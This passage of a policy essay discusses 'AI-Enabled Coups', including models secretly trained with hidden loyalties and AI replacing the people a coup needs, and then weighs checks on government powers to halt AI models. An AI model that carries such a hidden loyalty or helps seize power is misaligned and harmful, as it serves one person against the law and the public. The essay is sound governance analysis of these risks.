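Surveillance and autonomous weapons matter for another reason too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, that obstacle would shrink. The report describes three ways this could happen:

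- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person instead of the law.
- Someone could secretly train a loyalty into a model, which would then serve that person after a government had bought it and relied on it.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at cyberattacks, weapons design or strategy.

Davidson and colleagues think that leaders of AI companies, like politicians and generals, could attempt a coup. They recommend that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, and that several bodies share access to the most powerful capabilities.

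Davidson and colleagues analyze scenarios, so they cannot give a measured probability, and today's AI cannot replace an army. But their analysis shows a weakness in two of the arrangements of 2026. Anthropic's limits would deny a government two tools that a dictator would want, but a single company set those limits and could drop them. Giving the best models only to trusted partners keeps the models from criminals but also creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

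A power to stop AI systems could help a government stay in office even if it had no powerful AI of its own. For example, an opposition party might rely on one model to organise its volunteers, and an official could suspend that model three weeks before an election, citing a secret security threat. If a court cancelled the order a month later, the election would already be over. No public evidence suggests that an American official has done this, but Judge Lin found that officials had used a different national security power to punish a critic.

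### Checks that each side might accept

Courts often take longer to rule than the orders they review last. Anthropic won a temporary ruling in California 27 days after the February directives and a final one after six months, while the June export order lasted 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could last 45 days, during which judges could consider only constitutional objections. A hearing within a few days, before a judge who could see classified evidence, would help developers while still allowing the government to order an immediate halt.

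Publishing the orders would be harder to agree on. Anthropic accepts a blocking power if the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Officials can reply that describing a way around a model's safeguards would show attackers how to do it. They could still publish the order, its legal basis and its expiry date, and give the technical details only to the developer and the court.

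Requiring two officials to agree on a halt would make abuse harder, but it would also block some justified halts. Suppose each official would approve 10% of abusive orders and 90% of orders needed in a real emergency. If they judged independently, 1% of the abusive orders and 81% of the justified ones would pass. A law could reduce the number of justified halts blocked by letting one official order a halt that would expire after 72 hours unless the other confirmed it.

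The calculation depends on how independent the officials are. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Homeland Security Secretary to consult two colleagues, but all three serve the same president. A judge or a bipartisan commission would be a stronger check, though any administration that valued its freedom to act would probably resist it.

Developers would have to accept limits on their discretion too. If a model is too dangerous for general release, a written standard could set out who may use it, and rejected applicants could appeal to someone outside the company. This would partly address both Altman's complaint about the government and Konwinski's complaint about companies like Altman's.
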